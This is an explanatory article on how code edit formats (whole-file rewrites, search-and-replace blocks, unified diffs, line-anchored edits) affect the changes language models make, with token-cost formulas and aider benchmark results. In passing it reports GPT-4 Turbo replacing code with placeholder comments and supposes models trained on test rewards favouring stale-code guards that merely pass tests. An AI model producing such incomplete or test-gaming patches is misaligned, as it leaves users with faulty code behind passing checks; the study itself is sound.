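# How code edit formats shape the changes language models make

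## The four ways a model can write a code change

An edit format is the notation in which a language model writes a change to existing code, together with the program that applies the change to the file. Coding assistants need one because a language model produces only text and cannot modify a file directly. The model can write a new copy of the file, a list of substitutions, or an instruction to change a particular line, but another program must read that text, work out which part of the file it refers to, and save the result. That program usually belongs to the scaffold (or harness), the software around a model that shows it files, gives it tools and carries out its edits.

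Most code changes that models write today use one of four kinds of format. In a whole-file rewrite, the model outputs the complete new version of the file. In a search-and-replace block, it quotes a piece of the existing text and gives the text that replaces it. In a unified diff, the format displayed by the version-control program git, it marks removed lines with a minus sign and added lines with a plus sign, and includes unchanged lines to show where the changes belong. In a line-anchored edit, it identifies lines by number or by a short tag and gives their new content. In *CursorCore*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models to assist programmers and compared the same four formats under slightly different names.

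The choice of format affects speed and parsing, and it may also affect the changes models make. Some of these formats make it easy to add code but awkward to remove it, which may push models towards patches that add new code on top of the old.

### What an edit format has to do

Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *To Diff or Not to Diff?*, define an edit format as a pair of functions. Diff takes the source code C and the target code C′ and returns an edit. Patch takes the source code and an edit and returns code. For any C and C′ the pair must satisfy

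Patch(C, Diff(C, C′)) = C′

Diff(C, C′) is the difference between the old code C and the new code C′, and Patch applies that difference to C to reproduce C′ exactly. A whole-file rewrite is a special case in which Diff(C, C′) is C′ itself, so Patch ignores C and returns C′.

Some formats in use cannot represent every edit. *SWE-Tester* (2026), which trains models to write tests that reproduce reported bugs, avoids earlier formats that only allow a model to insert or replace whole functions, because the model then cannot edit imports or global constants, even to remove stale ones. It uses search-and-replace blocks instead, which can represent any edit to a file. Cheng and colleagues note that these patches can still fail if the source code contains the same characters as the markers that separate old text from new.

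Any Diff and Patch pair that satisfies the definition can express deleting a line as well as inserting one, so if formats do influence how much models delete, the cause must be how models write edits, not what the notation can express. Cheng and colleagues run Diff only to prepare training examples, where they already have the target code. When the model is used, it receives the source code and an instruction and generates the edit directly, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. There is no guarantee that this edit makes the intended change, or that Patch can apply it at all.

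### One fix, written four ways

Suppose a shop's file `pricing.py` holds this function, shown with line numbers:

```
1  def total(cart):
2      amount = sum(item.price for item in cart.items)
3      amount = amount * 0.9
4      return round(amount, 2)
```

Line 3 took ten per cent off during a promotion. The promotion has ended, nobody removed the line, and the shop now undercharges its customers. The correct fix is to delete line 3. As a whole-file rewrite, the model writes:

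```
pricing.py
def total(cart):
    amount = sum(item.price for item in cart.items)
    return round(amount, 2)
```

There is another way to stop the undercharging. Say that the cart still has a field called `promo`, false on every cart since the promotion closed. Then a guard placed above the stale line does the job:

```
pricing.py
def total(cart):
    amount = sum(item.price for item in cart.items)
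    if not cart.promo:
        return round(amount, 2)
    amount = amount * 0.9
    return round(amount, 2)
```

Both versions compute the right price. The second has two return statements and a discount that will never apply to a new cart. This version is a small accretive patch, which means it adds code around existing code when removing that code would have been enough.

A whole-file rewrite is easy to apply because the program simply overwrites the old file. *Edit formats*, from the documentation of the open-source terminal coding assistant aider, describes this as the simplest format, with the file's path on the line before the code. It also describes the format as slow and costly because the model returns the entire file even when only a few lines change. To delete line 3, the model leaves it out of the new copy, and nothing in the output shows whether the omission was deliberate.

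For search-and-replace blocks aider uses markers that resemble the ones git leaves in a file after a merge conflict. (It calls this format "diff", which invites confusion with the unified diff.) The deletion is a block with nothing in its lower half:

```
pricing.py
<<<<<<< SEARCH
    amount = amount * 0.9
=======
>>>>>>> REPLACE
```

The guard uses the same search text, and the model has to repeat the old line in the replacement in order to keep it:

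```
pricing.py
<<<<<<< SEARCH
    amount = amount * 0.9
=======
    if not cart.promo:
        return round(amount, 2)
    amount = amount * 0.9
>>>>>>> REPLACE
```

The program looks for the upper text in the file and puts the lower text in its place. So far deletion is, if anything, the shorter thing to write. The editing tool that Anthropic provides for its Claude models works on the same principle but changes the balance. According to Anthropic's *Text editor tool*, a command named `str_replace` swaps an exactly quoted string for a new one, and a separate command named `insert` places new text after a given line number. The tool has no delete command. To remove line 3 the model must quote it and supply an empty replacement:

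```
{"command": "str_replace", "path": "pricing.py",
 "old_str": "    amount = amount * 0.9\n", "new_str": ""}
```

To add the guard it need not quote anything:

```
{"command": "insert", "path": "pricing.py", "insert_line": 2,
 "insert_text": "    if not cart.promo:\n        return round(amount, 2)\n"}
```

The `\n` at the end of the quoted string stands for the line break. If the model omits it, the replacement leaves an empty line where the discount used to be.

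A unified diff begins with two header lines that name the old and the new file. Then come one or more hunks, each covering one contiguous area of change. In the specification from GNU, the free-software project behind the widely used diff and patch programs, each hunk opens with the line numbers it covers in both files, and lines common to both begin with a space. By default the diff program prints three unchanged lines around a change, and GNU's *Unified Format* adds that patch typically needs at least three to work properly. The example is so short that the whole function serves as context:

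```
--- pricing.py
+++ pricing.py
@@ -1,4 +1,3 @@
 def total(cart):
     amount = sum(item.price for item in cart.items)
-    amount = amount * 0.9
     return round(amount, 2)
```

The figures `-1,4 +1,3` mean that the hunk starts at line 1 and spans four lines of the old file and three of the new. For the guard the count goes up to six:

```
--- pricing.py
+++ pricing.py
@@ -1,4 +1,6 @@
 def total(cart):
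     amount = sum(item.price for item in cart.items)
+    if not cart.promo:
+        return round(amount, 2)
     amount = amount * 0.9
     return round(amount, 2)
```

The patch program first tries the line number in the hunk, adjusted by whatever offset the previous hunk needed. If the surrounding lines don't match there, it searches forwards and backwards through the file for a place where they do. If that fails too, it searches again while ignoring the outermost context lines, which is known as fuzz. According to the GNU manual page *Find Inexact Matches*, more fuzz raises the odds of a faulty patch. Models are poor at line numbers and counts, so aider uses a simplified format in which the hunk opens with `@@ ... @@` and omits them. This leaves only the hunk's text to locate the change, so the unified diff works like a search-and-replace block.

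Line-anchored edits vary more than the other families. GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, uses one variety for the suggestions it shows while a developer types, and *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) sets out its rules. Each edit gives a path and a line number, then at least one deleted line, then any added lines. The deletion is two lines long:

```
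pricing.py:3
-    amount = amount * 0.9
```

Since every edit must delete something, the model cannot simply insert. It deletes a neighbouring line and adds it back along with the new material:

```
pricing.py:3
-    amount = amount * 0.9
+    if not cart.promo:
+        return round(amount, 2)
+    amount = amount * 0.9
```

In another variety, the scaffold shows each line with a tag that is a checksum of its content. In an example by the programmer antirez, the model replaces line 10 by giving the line number, the four-character tag `Q8fA` and the new text, without quoting the old text. The program can then compare the tag with the line now at that position and detect whether the file has changed or the line number is wrong. To delete line 3 of `pricing.py`, the model would write the line number, the tag and an empty string.

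### When an edit does not apply

Every format except the whole-file rewrite depends on an anchor, which is the quoted text, line number or tag that marks where the edit goes. An apply failure happens when the program applying the edit rejects it because the anchor matches nothing or matches several places.

Both cases can happen with the discount line. If the model misquotes it as `amount *= 0.9`, which does the same arithmetic, the search finds no match. If a function called `refund` further down the file contains the identical line, the search finds two matches. Anthropic's documentation advises developers to send an error message back to the model in each case, and in the second to ask for more surrounding text. The model must then extend the quotation upwards until it is unique, perhaps as far as `def total(cart):`, and repeat in the replacement every quoted line that should stay. Some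 programs that apply edits are more lenient. The one built by Cheng and colleagues looks for an exact match first and, if it finds none, allows differences in whitespace and blank lines.

The model avoids these problems if it adds the guard with `insert`, which has no quoted text to get wrong. But if it gives line 3 instead of line 2, the guard lands below the discount, every new cart is still undercharged by ten per cent, and the tool reports no error. GNU's manual describes the same weakness in the older "normal" diff format, which has no context lines. In that format, patch can detect a wrong line number only at a change or delete command, where it can check the quoted old lines against the file. Microsoft's teams banned bare insertions, which delete no line, because of this problem. In their preliminary experiments, requiring a deleted line as an anchor reduced off-by-one errors in the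 line numbers.

Whether a deletion or an insertion is riskier therefore depends on the type of failure. With a tool like Anthropic's, a deletion is more likely to be rejected, while an insertion is more likely to go in the wrong place without an error. The model gets an error message as soon as an edit is rejected, but a misplaced insertion may not be noticed until a test fails, if it is noticed at all.

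Deletions are no longer protected when the program relies only on line numbers. Cheng and colleagues applied unified diffs with a patch tool that skipped the usual consistency check. Almost every edit applied, but a linter, which inspects code for errors without running it, found significant damage in the results. In `pricing.py`, a deletion aimed at line 2 instead of line 3 would remove the sum and leave the discount with nothing to multiply.

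Whole-file rewrites cannot fail to apply in this sense, but they can lose code. According to aider's documentation, GPT-4 Turbo models tended to replace large sections with a comment such as "original code here". Overwriting the file with such an answer deletes the code that the comment stands for. An edit can also apply but add lines that duplicate the code just before or after the insertion point, which Microsoft's teams class as a critical defect.

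### Three claims inside one suspicion

The idea that formats make models pile up code combines three claims, and each can be true or false without settling the others:

1. Some formats make deletion costlier or riskier to write than addition.
2. Models respond to that difference by adding code where they would otherwise have deleted it.
3. Their patches therefore grow more accretive.

One can examine the first claim, about notations and the programs that apply them, by counting tokens and failed edits. The answer already differs between tools, since `insert` favours the guard while Copilot's notation makes the guard longer than the deletion. The second claim, about behaviour, is the hardest to establish, because a model whose deletion fails might just quote the line again, correctly. To test it, an experimenter would have to change the format, hold the model and the task fixed, and compare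 the patches. Collections of submitted patches offer evidence of how far models add code rather than removing it, but they cannot by themselves identify the cause, because a model might leave stale code in place in any notation.

Most published comparisons of edit formats measure how many edits apply or how many tasks pass their tests, not how much code the models delete. In *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon*, the developer _can1357 (2026) credits the improvement to a change of edit tool alone. But such a gain can come entirely from fewer rejected or garbled edits, with no change in deletions. Both repairs of `total` apply cleanly and pass a test that fills a new cart and checks the price, so neither score distinguishes them. In real repositories, *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (2026) found that patches that passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from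 actual bug reports, kept a quarter to a third of the code that the projects' own developers had deleted.

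## What adding and deleting cost in each format

A language model writes one token at a time, so the number of tokens in an edit is a reasonable measure of the work needed to produce it. The edit format largely determines that number, so we can calculate where deleting takes more tokens than adding, and how many more, without running a model. Evidence on whether models respond to this difference is limited.

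### A formula for each format

Let T be the number of tokens in the file, d the number the edit deletes and a the number it adds. Some formats also need c tokens of quoted context to locate the edit, and some need r tokens to refer to a line. The formulas omit the few tokens used for file names, markers and brackets because their number is roughly the same for any edit.

In a whole-file rewrite, the model writes every kept line and every new line, a total of T − d + a tokens, so deleting code shortens the output.

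With search-and-replace blocks, a deletion takes about d, for the quoted lines. An insertion takes 2c + a, because the model writes the anchor text twice as well as the new text. In *Diffs vs. Whole Files*, Andrejev (2026) trained two small models to edit Dart code. One training example repeats an import statement in both halves of the block just to place a new `main` function below it.

A unified diff contains the context once, plus the deleted and added lines, so its length is c + d + a. A line-anchored edit that can specify a range of lines has length r + a, and a pure deletion in that format has length r, however many lines it removes.

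Suppose a file has 200 lines with ten tokens per line, and 30 of those lines belong to a feature that should no longer run. The model can delete them, which removes 300 tokens, or insert a three-line guard above them that returns early, which adds 30 tokens. This example assumes one anchor line for the search-and-replace insertion, six context lines for the unified diff, and ten tokens for a line reference.

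| Format | Deletion | Insertion | Delete 30 lines | Add a three-line guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-file rewrite | T − d | T + a | 1,700 | 2,030 |
| Search-and-replace block | d | 2c + a | 300 | 50 |
| Unified diff | c + d | c + a | 360 | 90 |
| Line-anchored edit | r | r + a | 10 | 40 |

Whether the guard or the deletion is shorter to write depends on the format. The deletion is six times as long as the guard in a search-and-replace block and four times as long in a unified diff. It is about a sixth shorter than the guard in a whole-file rewrite and a quarter of the guard's length in a line-anchored edit. If models tend to choose the shorter edit, they should add code instead of deleting it more often with search-and-replace and unified diffs than with whole-file or line-anchored output.

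*Copy-as-Decode* (Liu, 2026) measured about 24 milliseconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on a single A100 graphics processor. At that speed, a search-and-replace block takes 1.2 seconds to write for the guard and 7.2 seconds for the deletion. A whole-file rewrite takes more than 40 seconds for either edit.

### When the guard stops being cheaper

Adding a guard is a shorter edit than deleting the code only when there is enough code to delete. With search-and-replace, d must exceed 2c + a, which is 50 tokens or five lines in this example. In a unified diff, both edits include the same amount of context, so the guard is shorter once the deletion exceeds three lines. The stale discount in `pricing.py` was a single line, so deleting it is the shorter edit in both formats. If edit length does cause accretion, the effect should therefore appear only when there are more than a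 few lines to remove.

The amount of context needed also varies with the code. To build training examples for one of their diff formats, Cheng and colleagues started at the edit and repeatedly added one line above and one below until the quoted text occurred only once in the file. In repetitive code, that can take several lines. If the guard needs five anchor lines instead of one, it takes 130 tokens, and deleting up to thirteen lines is the shorter edit.

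Removing a feature often means editing several places, because its imports and the calls to it have to go too. A line-anchored deletion in k places comes to k times r, while the guard is still r + a. With the numbers above, the two are equal at four places, and beyond that the guard is the smaller edit even in a line-anchored format.

Which format pushes models most strongly towards deleting also depends on whether they are sensitive to the ratio between two lengths or to the difference. The line-anchored edit gives the strongest push if the ratio matters. If the difference matters, the whole-file rewrite does, because the deletion saves 330 tokens in that format and only 30 in the line-anchored one. The formulas alone don't show which comparison would apply, if either does.

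### Tools that mix the costs

Editing tools often combine parts of several formats. With Anthropic's tool, the model quotes the text it wants to delete but gives only a line number to insert. The deletion therefore takes 300 tokens and the guard 40, a wider gap than in any row of the table. This gap holds only if the model has no other way to edit. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied 4,000 runs of two coding agents and counted the Unix command `sed` among their editing commands, along with `str_replace` and `insert`. A model with access to a command line can delete thirty lines with `sed -i '3,32d'` and the name of the file, which takes about as many tokens as a line reference.

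The notation in *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* uses about as many tokens as a search-and-replace block. The model writes out every line it deletes, so removing thirty lines takes about 310 tokens. Adding the guard takes r + 2c + a, or 60 tokens, because every insertion rewrites a neighbouring line.

antirez designed the tagged-line tool to avoid exactly this quoting, in an agent for models that run on the user's own machine, where every token is slow. Each line's checksum tag takes 2.5 tokens on average. For a multi-line edit the model lists the number and tag of each line, so the cost of a deletion still grows with its length, only more slowly. Thirty tags come to 75 tokens, and the line numbers and separators might double that, against 300 for quoting the lines. The examples in the post all replace lines, so an insertion made the same way would have to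 rewrite the neighbouring line too, at about 50 tokens. Even here, then, the guard is shorter than a thirty-line deletion.

The tags in a full view of the 200-line file add 500 tokens, which the model has to read whether or not it edits anything. But reading is much faster than writing. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, Liu found that processing 512 existing tokens in one pass was 90.5 times faster than generating the same number one by one. By that measure, reading 500 tokens of tags takes about as long as writing five or six. For comparison, the description of Anthropic's editing tool adds 700 tokens to what the model reads. antirez expected the largest savings when an agent deletes a lot of text, and reported that edits became much faster and more reliable, but did not measure the savings.

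The post also proposes a more compact variant, with one checksum for the whole file instead of one for each line. The model could then delete lines by giving a range such as `10:23`, so it would not have to write more to delete more lines. But any change elsewhere in the file would invalidate the edit.

oh-my-pi, a coding agent that the developer can1357 publishes on GitHub, uses this kind of check. Its anchors are valid only if the complete file matches the version that the model saw. According to the agent's documentation page *edit*, the model copies a four-character tag for the file and then writes commands such as `delete 4..5` or `insert after 5:`. A delete command takes no text at all, and the program rejects it if the model supplies any. This is the format that comes closest to the last row of the table.

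### The formulas against real edits

Liu also compared how long each format was on 97 real edits with known correct results: 31 changes to prose documents, 33 Python bug fixes and 33 JavaScript bug fixes. A program wrote the difference between each original and its corrected version in every format, then applied it and checked whether the result matched. No model chose or wrote these edits, so differences in length come only from the formats. The table gives the average number of tokens per edit. The unified diff produced the correct result every time.

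| Edits | Whole-file rewrite | Search-and-replace | Unified diff | Search-and-replace failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 prose | 694.6 | 44.8 | 67.1 | 6 |
| 33 Python | 53.8 | 38.0 | 54.9 | 2 |
| 33 JavaScript | 103.7 | 60.5 | 83.2 | 3 |
| All 97 | 273.5 | 47.8 | 68.4 | 11 |

The overall order matches the formulas. Most bug fixes replace a few lines, which takes about d + a tokens as a search-and-replace block and c + d + a as a unified diff. The header and context make the unified diff about 20 tokens longer.

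The long prose documents account for most of the whole-file average. On the Python fixes, a complete rewrite is slightly shorter than a unified diff. This also follows from the formulas, since T − d + a is less than c + d + a whenever T is less than c + 2d, as it easily is for a short function. Cheng and colleagues found the same in their synthetic Python training data, where a diff with at least three lines of context was shorter than the full code in 22 per cent of examples in one collection and 15 per cent in another. For JavaScript changes from GitHub, the diff was shorter in 53 per cent of cases. Diffs save tokens when the file is long and the change is small.

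Liu's averages combine deletions and insertions, so they support the ranking of the formats but cannot confirm the sixfold gap between deleting thirty lines and guarding them.

### Which mistakes the program catches

The formulas assume that the edit works on the first attempt. If it fails, the consequences depend on the format, and some failures leave extra code behind.

| Format | What the program rejects | How old code stays | How good code disappears | How a line ends up twice |
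|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-file rewrite | Nothing | The model copies the stale line with the rest | The model skips a line or writes a placeholder | The model writes a passage twice |
| Search-and-replace block | Search text with no match, or several in a strict program | A lenient program edits the wrong match | The replacement omits the anchor line | The replacement repeats a line just outside the search text |
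| Unified diff | Context or deleted lines that do not match the file | The stale line has a space where it needs a minus | A good line has a minus where it needs a space | An added line repeats a context line |
| Line-anchored edit | An outdated tag or a line number past the end of the file | The range stops short | The range runs too far | The range misses an old line that the new text repeats |

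In a whole-file rewrite, deleting a line takes fewer tokens than keeping it, but the easiest mistake for a model that is copying is to keep the old code. If the model copies a stale line, the program that applies the edit won't report an error.

Search-and-replace produces the most visible errors. *CODESTRUCT* (2026) examined logs of coding agents working on SWE-bench Verified and attributed failed string replacements mainly to ambiguous anchors and mismatched formatting or whitespace. The tool reported these errors, so the agents could recover from them.

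Long deletions and short insertions tend to fail for different reasons here. Suppose a model miscopies one token in a thousand, with each error independent. It would copy a ten-token anchor for an insertion correctly 99 per cent of the time, but a 300-token quotation for a deletion only 74 per cent of the time (0.999 to the power of 300). The long quotation is therefore much more likely to match nothing, while the short anchor is more likely to match in two places. Cheng and colleagues blamed the frequent apply failures of one of their formats on models that quoted too little for the anchor to be unique.

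Some programs accept an ambiguous anchor and change the first match. The program in Liu's comparison did this, and all 11 search-and-replace failures were wrong edits that it applied without reporting an error. Andrejev made the same choice, reasoning that otherwise every short, generic search text would fail, but acknowledged that it can silently change the wrong passage. If `refund` came before `total` in the shop's code and correctly contained the same discount line, an edit meant to remove the stale line from `total` would instead remove the necessary one from `refund`.

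Some programs also accept approximate quotations. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an editing tool that tries nine ways of matching, from exact text to progressively looser comparisons. One of them looks for the first and last lines of the quotation and scores the similarity of the text between them, with a threshold of 0.3 when there are several candidates. The tool then replaces the text it found in the file, even if that text differs from the quotation. This makes long deletions much easier, but it can also delete lines the model never quoted, such as lines a colleague added in the middle after the model read the file.

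Besides the line numbers, which *SWE-Tester* also warns about, unified diffs have a weakness in how they mark deletions. Only the first character distinguishes a line to keep from a line to delete, and the program checks both against the file in the same way. If the model puts a space instead of a minus before the stale discount, every line of the hunk still matches and the discount stays in the file. The line counts in the hunk header could expose the mistake, but aider's simplified version of the format leaves them out.

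Line-anchored formats depend on correct line numbers, and Liu tested how much. The *Copy-as-Decode* format lists line ranges to copy from the old file, with new text in between, so a line is deleted if no range includes it. Starting from correct edits, Liu randomly shifted each end of each range by at most one line. The share of edits that produced exactly the right result fell from 100 per cent to 15.48 per cent overall, with 24.76 per cent on Python and 12.68 per cent on JavaScript. A range that starts one line too late loses a line, and one that starts too early can bring back a line the edit should have deleted. If two ranges overlap, the shared line appears twice.

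Deleting a range also requires two correct line numbers, whereas an insertion requires one. If errors are independent, a model that gets 95 per cent of line numbers right would place 95 per cent of its insertions correctly but only about 90 per cent of its deletions. Liu trained a small model of 1.5 billion parameters on the copying format, and it identified the start of a range correctly in 64 to 66 per cent of cases but the end in only 45 to 51 per cent. So the format that uses the fewest tokens for a deletion also requires more precision for deletions than for insertions. oh-my-pi avoids this problem with its `delete block N` command, in which the model gives the line where a function or loop begins and the program finds where it ends.

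A tag for the whole file does nothing about a badly chosen range. It confirms that the file has not changed since the model read it. Suppose the model decides to replace the function `total` and supplies the three correct lines, but gives the range as 1 to 3 when the old function has four lines. The tag is valid, the edit applies, and the function now ends like this:

```
    return round(amount, 2)
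    return round(amount, 2)
```

Python never reaches the second return, so the tests pass and the extra line stays. Tagging each line, as antirez does, gives more protection because a wrong line number paired with the right line's tag causes a mismatch. But this edit would pass that check too, since the model listed three real lines with their correct tags.

oh-my-pi does catch one related mistake. If an edit reproduces the existing lines exactly, the program returns an error that tells the model to look for the bug elsewhere and includes the warning "Do NOT widen the payload or add lines; verify the anchor first." The warning is aimed at the behaviour that the suspicion is about, a model that responds to a failed edit by adding more code. The documentation does not give a rate for it.

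A rejected edit does not always change the final patch. Liu and colleagues describe two runs of the agent SWE-agent on the same bug in the web framework Django. With the model Devstral-Small, the agent edited the file line by line, repeated a failed edit twice, looked at the file again and then changed a different block. With DeepSeek-V3, it made the whole change in one edit. The final patches were almost the same, so in this single pair of runs the failed edits added steps but had little effect on the code.

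### Whether models respond to length

The number of tokens an edit takes can shape patches only if models in some way favour shorter output. The nearest test is an experiment by Cheng and colleagues, who told three large models to choose, for each editing task, whichever of two formats would take fewer tokens. The models could write out the full code or use BlockDiff, the researchers' own diff format, which rewrites whole blocks such as loops and branches. The prompt described BlockDiff and gave one example. The researchers then converted each answer into the other format and counted the tokens in both.

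GPT-5 chose the shorter format in 56.51 per cent of cases, Qwen2.5-72B in 50.41 per cent and DeepSeek-V3.2 in 25.34 per cent. Cheng and colleagues conclude that language models do not naturally consider how long an edit will be in each format.

The results for Qwen and DeepSeek are hard to interpret because 40 per cent of Qwen's answers and 58 per cent of DeepSeek's contained no valid edit. Many of these were ordinary unified diffs, which the program could not apply. Among valid answers, GPT-5 chose the right format 61 per cent of the time, DeepSeek 60 per cent and Qwen 84 per cent. Qwen's score may have little to do with length, though. If most of its invalid answers were attempts at a diff, most of its valid ones were full code, which is often shorter on short tasks anyway. GPT-5's results are the clearest, since only 7 per cent of its answers were invalid. In 24 per cent of all cases,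 it chose the wrong format by a margin of more than half in tokens.

This makes one version of the suspicion less plausible, that a model compares a 300-token deletion with a 50-token guard and picks the shorter one. GPT-5 did poorly at a similar comparison even when the prompt explicitly asked for it. But in that experiment GPT-5 chose the notation for a given change, while the suspicion is about which change a model makes when it can't choose the notation. The experiment also used a version of GPT-5 from August 2025, and later models may judge length better.

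Training could still give a model a preference for short output, even if the model doesn't compare lengths as it writes. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned a much smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, on examples that always used the shorter format, and it then chose correctly 91.02 per cent of the time. It had learned from the examples which kinds of task suit which format. For future work they suggest reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, with a reward that balances correct code against token count. If tests decide what counts as correct, a model trained this way on search-and-replace blocks would earn more for a short guard than for a long deletion that passes the same tests. If it could use a command like `delete 3..32`, it would earn more for the deletion.

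## Benchmarks run by the makers of coding tools

Developers of coding tools have compared edit formats since at least 2023, because every rejected edit wastes their users' time and money. They have models write edits and then run the programs that apply them, so their results include mistakes that token counts miss. Most of their tasks involve adding or changing code, and only aider's refactoring benchmark requires a deletion in every task.

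### Filling in empty functions

*GPT code editing benchmarks*, published in 2023 by the developer of the coding tool aider, tested OpenAI's models on 133 Python exercises from the teaching site Exercism. Each exercise has instructions, a file of empty functions or classes, and unit tests that the model never sees. The model fills in the file and aider runs the tests. If any fail, aider sends the model the first 50 lines of the error output and allows one more attempt.

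Aider's developer compared whole-file rewrites with search-and-replace blocks. The models wrote each format either as plain text or inside JSON, through OpenAI's function-calling interface. Plain-text whole-file rewrites were the most reliable format across the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models. With them, the February version of GPT-3.5 solved 46 per cent of the exercises at the first attempt and the June versions solved 39 per cent. With plain-text search-and-replace blocks, the February version solved 30 per cent and the June versions about 19 per cent. GPT-4 did about equally well with both formats, and aider kept search-and-replace for it because rewriting whole files was slower and more expensive.

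The JSON formats did worse than plain-text rewrites for every model. Aider's developer thought that a complicated format makes edits harder to apply and also makes the model write worse code. The suspicion about deletion also depends on the format affecting what the model writes. But the scores cannot separate the two effects, because an exercise fails whether the code is wrong or the edit is garbled.

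In the search-and-replace format, GPT-3.5 also often quoted the entire original file in the upper half of the block and wrote the entire updated file in the lower half. The formulas for edit length assume that a model quotes only what it needs to. For the 200-line file in the earlier example, a block like this takes 3,700 tokens to delete the thirty lines and 4,030 to add the guard, so the deletion is the shorter edit, as it is in a whole-file rewrite. The number of tokens a deletion takes therefore depends partly on how the model uses the format.

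None of this shows how well the models delete code. They are prompted to keep the empty functions and implement them, so a correct answer is almost entirely new code.

### A benchmark that requires a deletion

Later in 2023, aider's developer studied GPT-4 Turbo's tendency to write placeholder comments in place of code, which users called laziness. This happened only two or three times on the Exercism exercises, in those with the most code. *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy* uses a benchmark that the developer built from larger files to provoke this behavior.

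In each of the benchmark's 89 tasks, the model must move a method out of its class and make it a standalone function. In one task, the model must do this with the method `_set_csrf_cookie`, keeping its name and updating every call to it. A script found the tasks by searching nine popular Python projects. It parsed each file into an abstract syntax tree, in which each node represents a piece of the program such as a call or a comparison. It then chose methods with at least about 100 nodes, in classes with at least twice as much code as the method. The chosen methods never use `self`, Python's name for the object a method belongs to, so a model can move them without rewriting them.

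The scoring program doesn't run the code. It checks that the file is valid Python, that the function now exists outside the class, and that the function has about as many nodes as the old method. It also checks that the class still exists and has shrunk by about the size of the method. Suppose the class has 600 nodes and the method 200:

| What the model does | Nodes in the new function | Nodes left in the class | Result |
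|---|---|---|---|
| Moves the method | 200 | 400 | Pass |
| Copies the method and leaves the original | 200 | 600 | Fail |
| Deletes the method and adds no function | None | 400 | Fail |
| Moves the method but replaces its body with a comment | 10 | 400 | Fail |
| Moves the method and deletes part of another | 200 | 300 | Fail |

The second row is a small patch that adds the new function but leaves the old method in the class. It would probably pass ordinary tests, since the new function works and nothing calls the old method. It fails here because the class has not shrunk. A model could still replace the old method with a one-line method that calls the new function, and the class might then be close enough to the right size to pass.

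The developer ran two versions of GPT-4 on the benchmark, and both did much better with unified diffs:

| Model | Search-and-replace block | Unified diff |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (gpt-4-1106-preview) | 20% | 61% |
| June 2023 GPT-4 (gpt-4-0613) | 26% | 59% |

The June model could not have scored above 72 per cent, because 28 per cent of the files were too long for it to read. Emotional appeals in the prompt, such as a claim that the user was blind and had no hands, lowered the scores in both formats.

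### What the refactoring score mixes together

GPT-4 Turbo wrote lazy comments in 12 tasks with search-and-replace blocks and in 4 with unified diffs, which is the threefold reduction in the title. This reduction explains only part of the rise in score from about 18 solved tasks to about 54. Even if lazy comments caused all 12 tasks containing them to fail, about 59 other tasks failed with search-and-replace blocks for some other reason.

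In some of those 59, the model may have copied the method without deleting the original. In others, it may have broken the syntax, misquoted the search text or damaged another part of the class. Aider's developer published the overall scores and the number of lazy comments, but not how many answers failed each check, so we can't tell how many failed because the model didn't delete the original method.

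Even that breakdown would not show why a class stayed the same size. The program may have rejected the model's attempt to delete the method, which would mean that deletion is error-prone in that format. Or the model may never have tried, which could mean that it avoids deleting. Telling the two apart would require reading the edits that the model wrote, including the rejected ones.

GPT-4 Turbo solved three times as many tasks with unified diffs as with search-and-replace blocks, and the results count against shorter edits as the explanation. To move a 300-token method, the model writes it twice in either format, once to delete it and once to add it elsewhere. With the amounts of context assumed earlier, this takes about 720 tokens in a unified diff and 620 in search-and-replace blocks.

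Aider's developer suggests that a model writing a diff behaves as if a strict program will read it and is less inclined to leave informal notes for a person. This is a guess, and the comparison doesn't isolate this effect. The higher score could also come partly from models having seen many diffs in training, from aider's special instructions for writing diffs, or from its leniency in applying them.

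### How aider made unified diffs work

The special instructions in Aider's prompt tell the model to replace whole blocks of code. If the model has to rename a variable that appears on three lines of a five-line function, a minimal diff removes the three old lines, adds the three new ones and keeps the other two as context, so old and new code alternate. Under Aider's instructions, the model should instead remove all five lines and then write all five again.

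Without this prompting, aider recorded 30 to 50 per cent more editing errors, meaning hunks that failed to apply or applied wrongly and produced invalid code. The developer's explanation is that the prompting lets the model write each version of the function in one piece, and that a longer hunk is less likely to match an unrelated part of the file.

The models made fewer errors here when they quoted more, which complicates the earlier estimate that long deletions are riskier. Removing a complete block may be easier than picking out the right lines within it. But these edits were replacements, in which the model immediately rewrote most of the code it removed, and the results could be different for pure deletions.

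The number of minus signs in a model's output is therefore also a poor measure of how much it deletes. In the renaming example, the model marks five lines for removal, but the file ends up no shorter. Measuring deletion requires comparing the file before and after the edit.

Aider then applies the diffs leniently. If a hunk doesn't match, it tries a series of repairs, such as ignoring a uniform difference in indentation, splitting the hunk into smaller ones, or using less of the surrounding context. When the developer turned these repairs off, editing errors rose ninefold on the Exercism exercises, which are separate from the refactoring benchmark.

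One of these repairs works for additions but not for deletions. The GPT models sometimes began a new line with a space instead of a plus sign, which marks the line as already in the file. Aider compares the hunk with the file, finds that the line isn't there, and treats it as an addition. This comparison can't detect a missing minus sign, because a line meant for deletion is already in the file.

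Long deletions are also more prone to another common error. Aider's developer reports that the models often left out comments, documentation strings and blank lines when they quoted existing code. To delete a long function, a model has to reproduce all of these. Aider can repair some of these edits, but the developer doesn't report how many of them were deletions.

### Aider's later results

Aider now ranks models on a harder set of 225 Exercism exercises in six programming languages. The highest scores on its leaderboard come from runs between June and August 2025. Most of these runs used plain search-and-replace blocks, and the Gemini model used a variant that aider calls "diff-fenced".

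| Model | Exercises solved | Exercises with correctly formatted edits | Lazy comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | 88.0% | 91.6% | 3 |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 86.7% | 88.4% | 0 |
| o3-pro, high effort | 84.9% | 97.8% | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro preview | 83.1% | 99.6% | 0 |
| GPT-5, low effort | 81.3% | 86.7% | 1 |
| o3, high effort | 81.3% | 94.7% | 0 |

None of these runs used unified diffs, which had done so well with GPT-4 Turbo. The laziness that led aider to adopt them had almost disappeared by 2025, at least on these exercises. The leaderboard lists each of these models with only one format, so it does not show whether another would have worked better.

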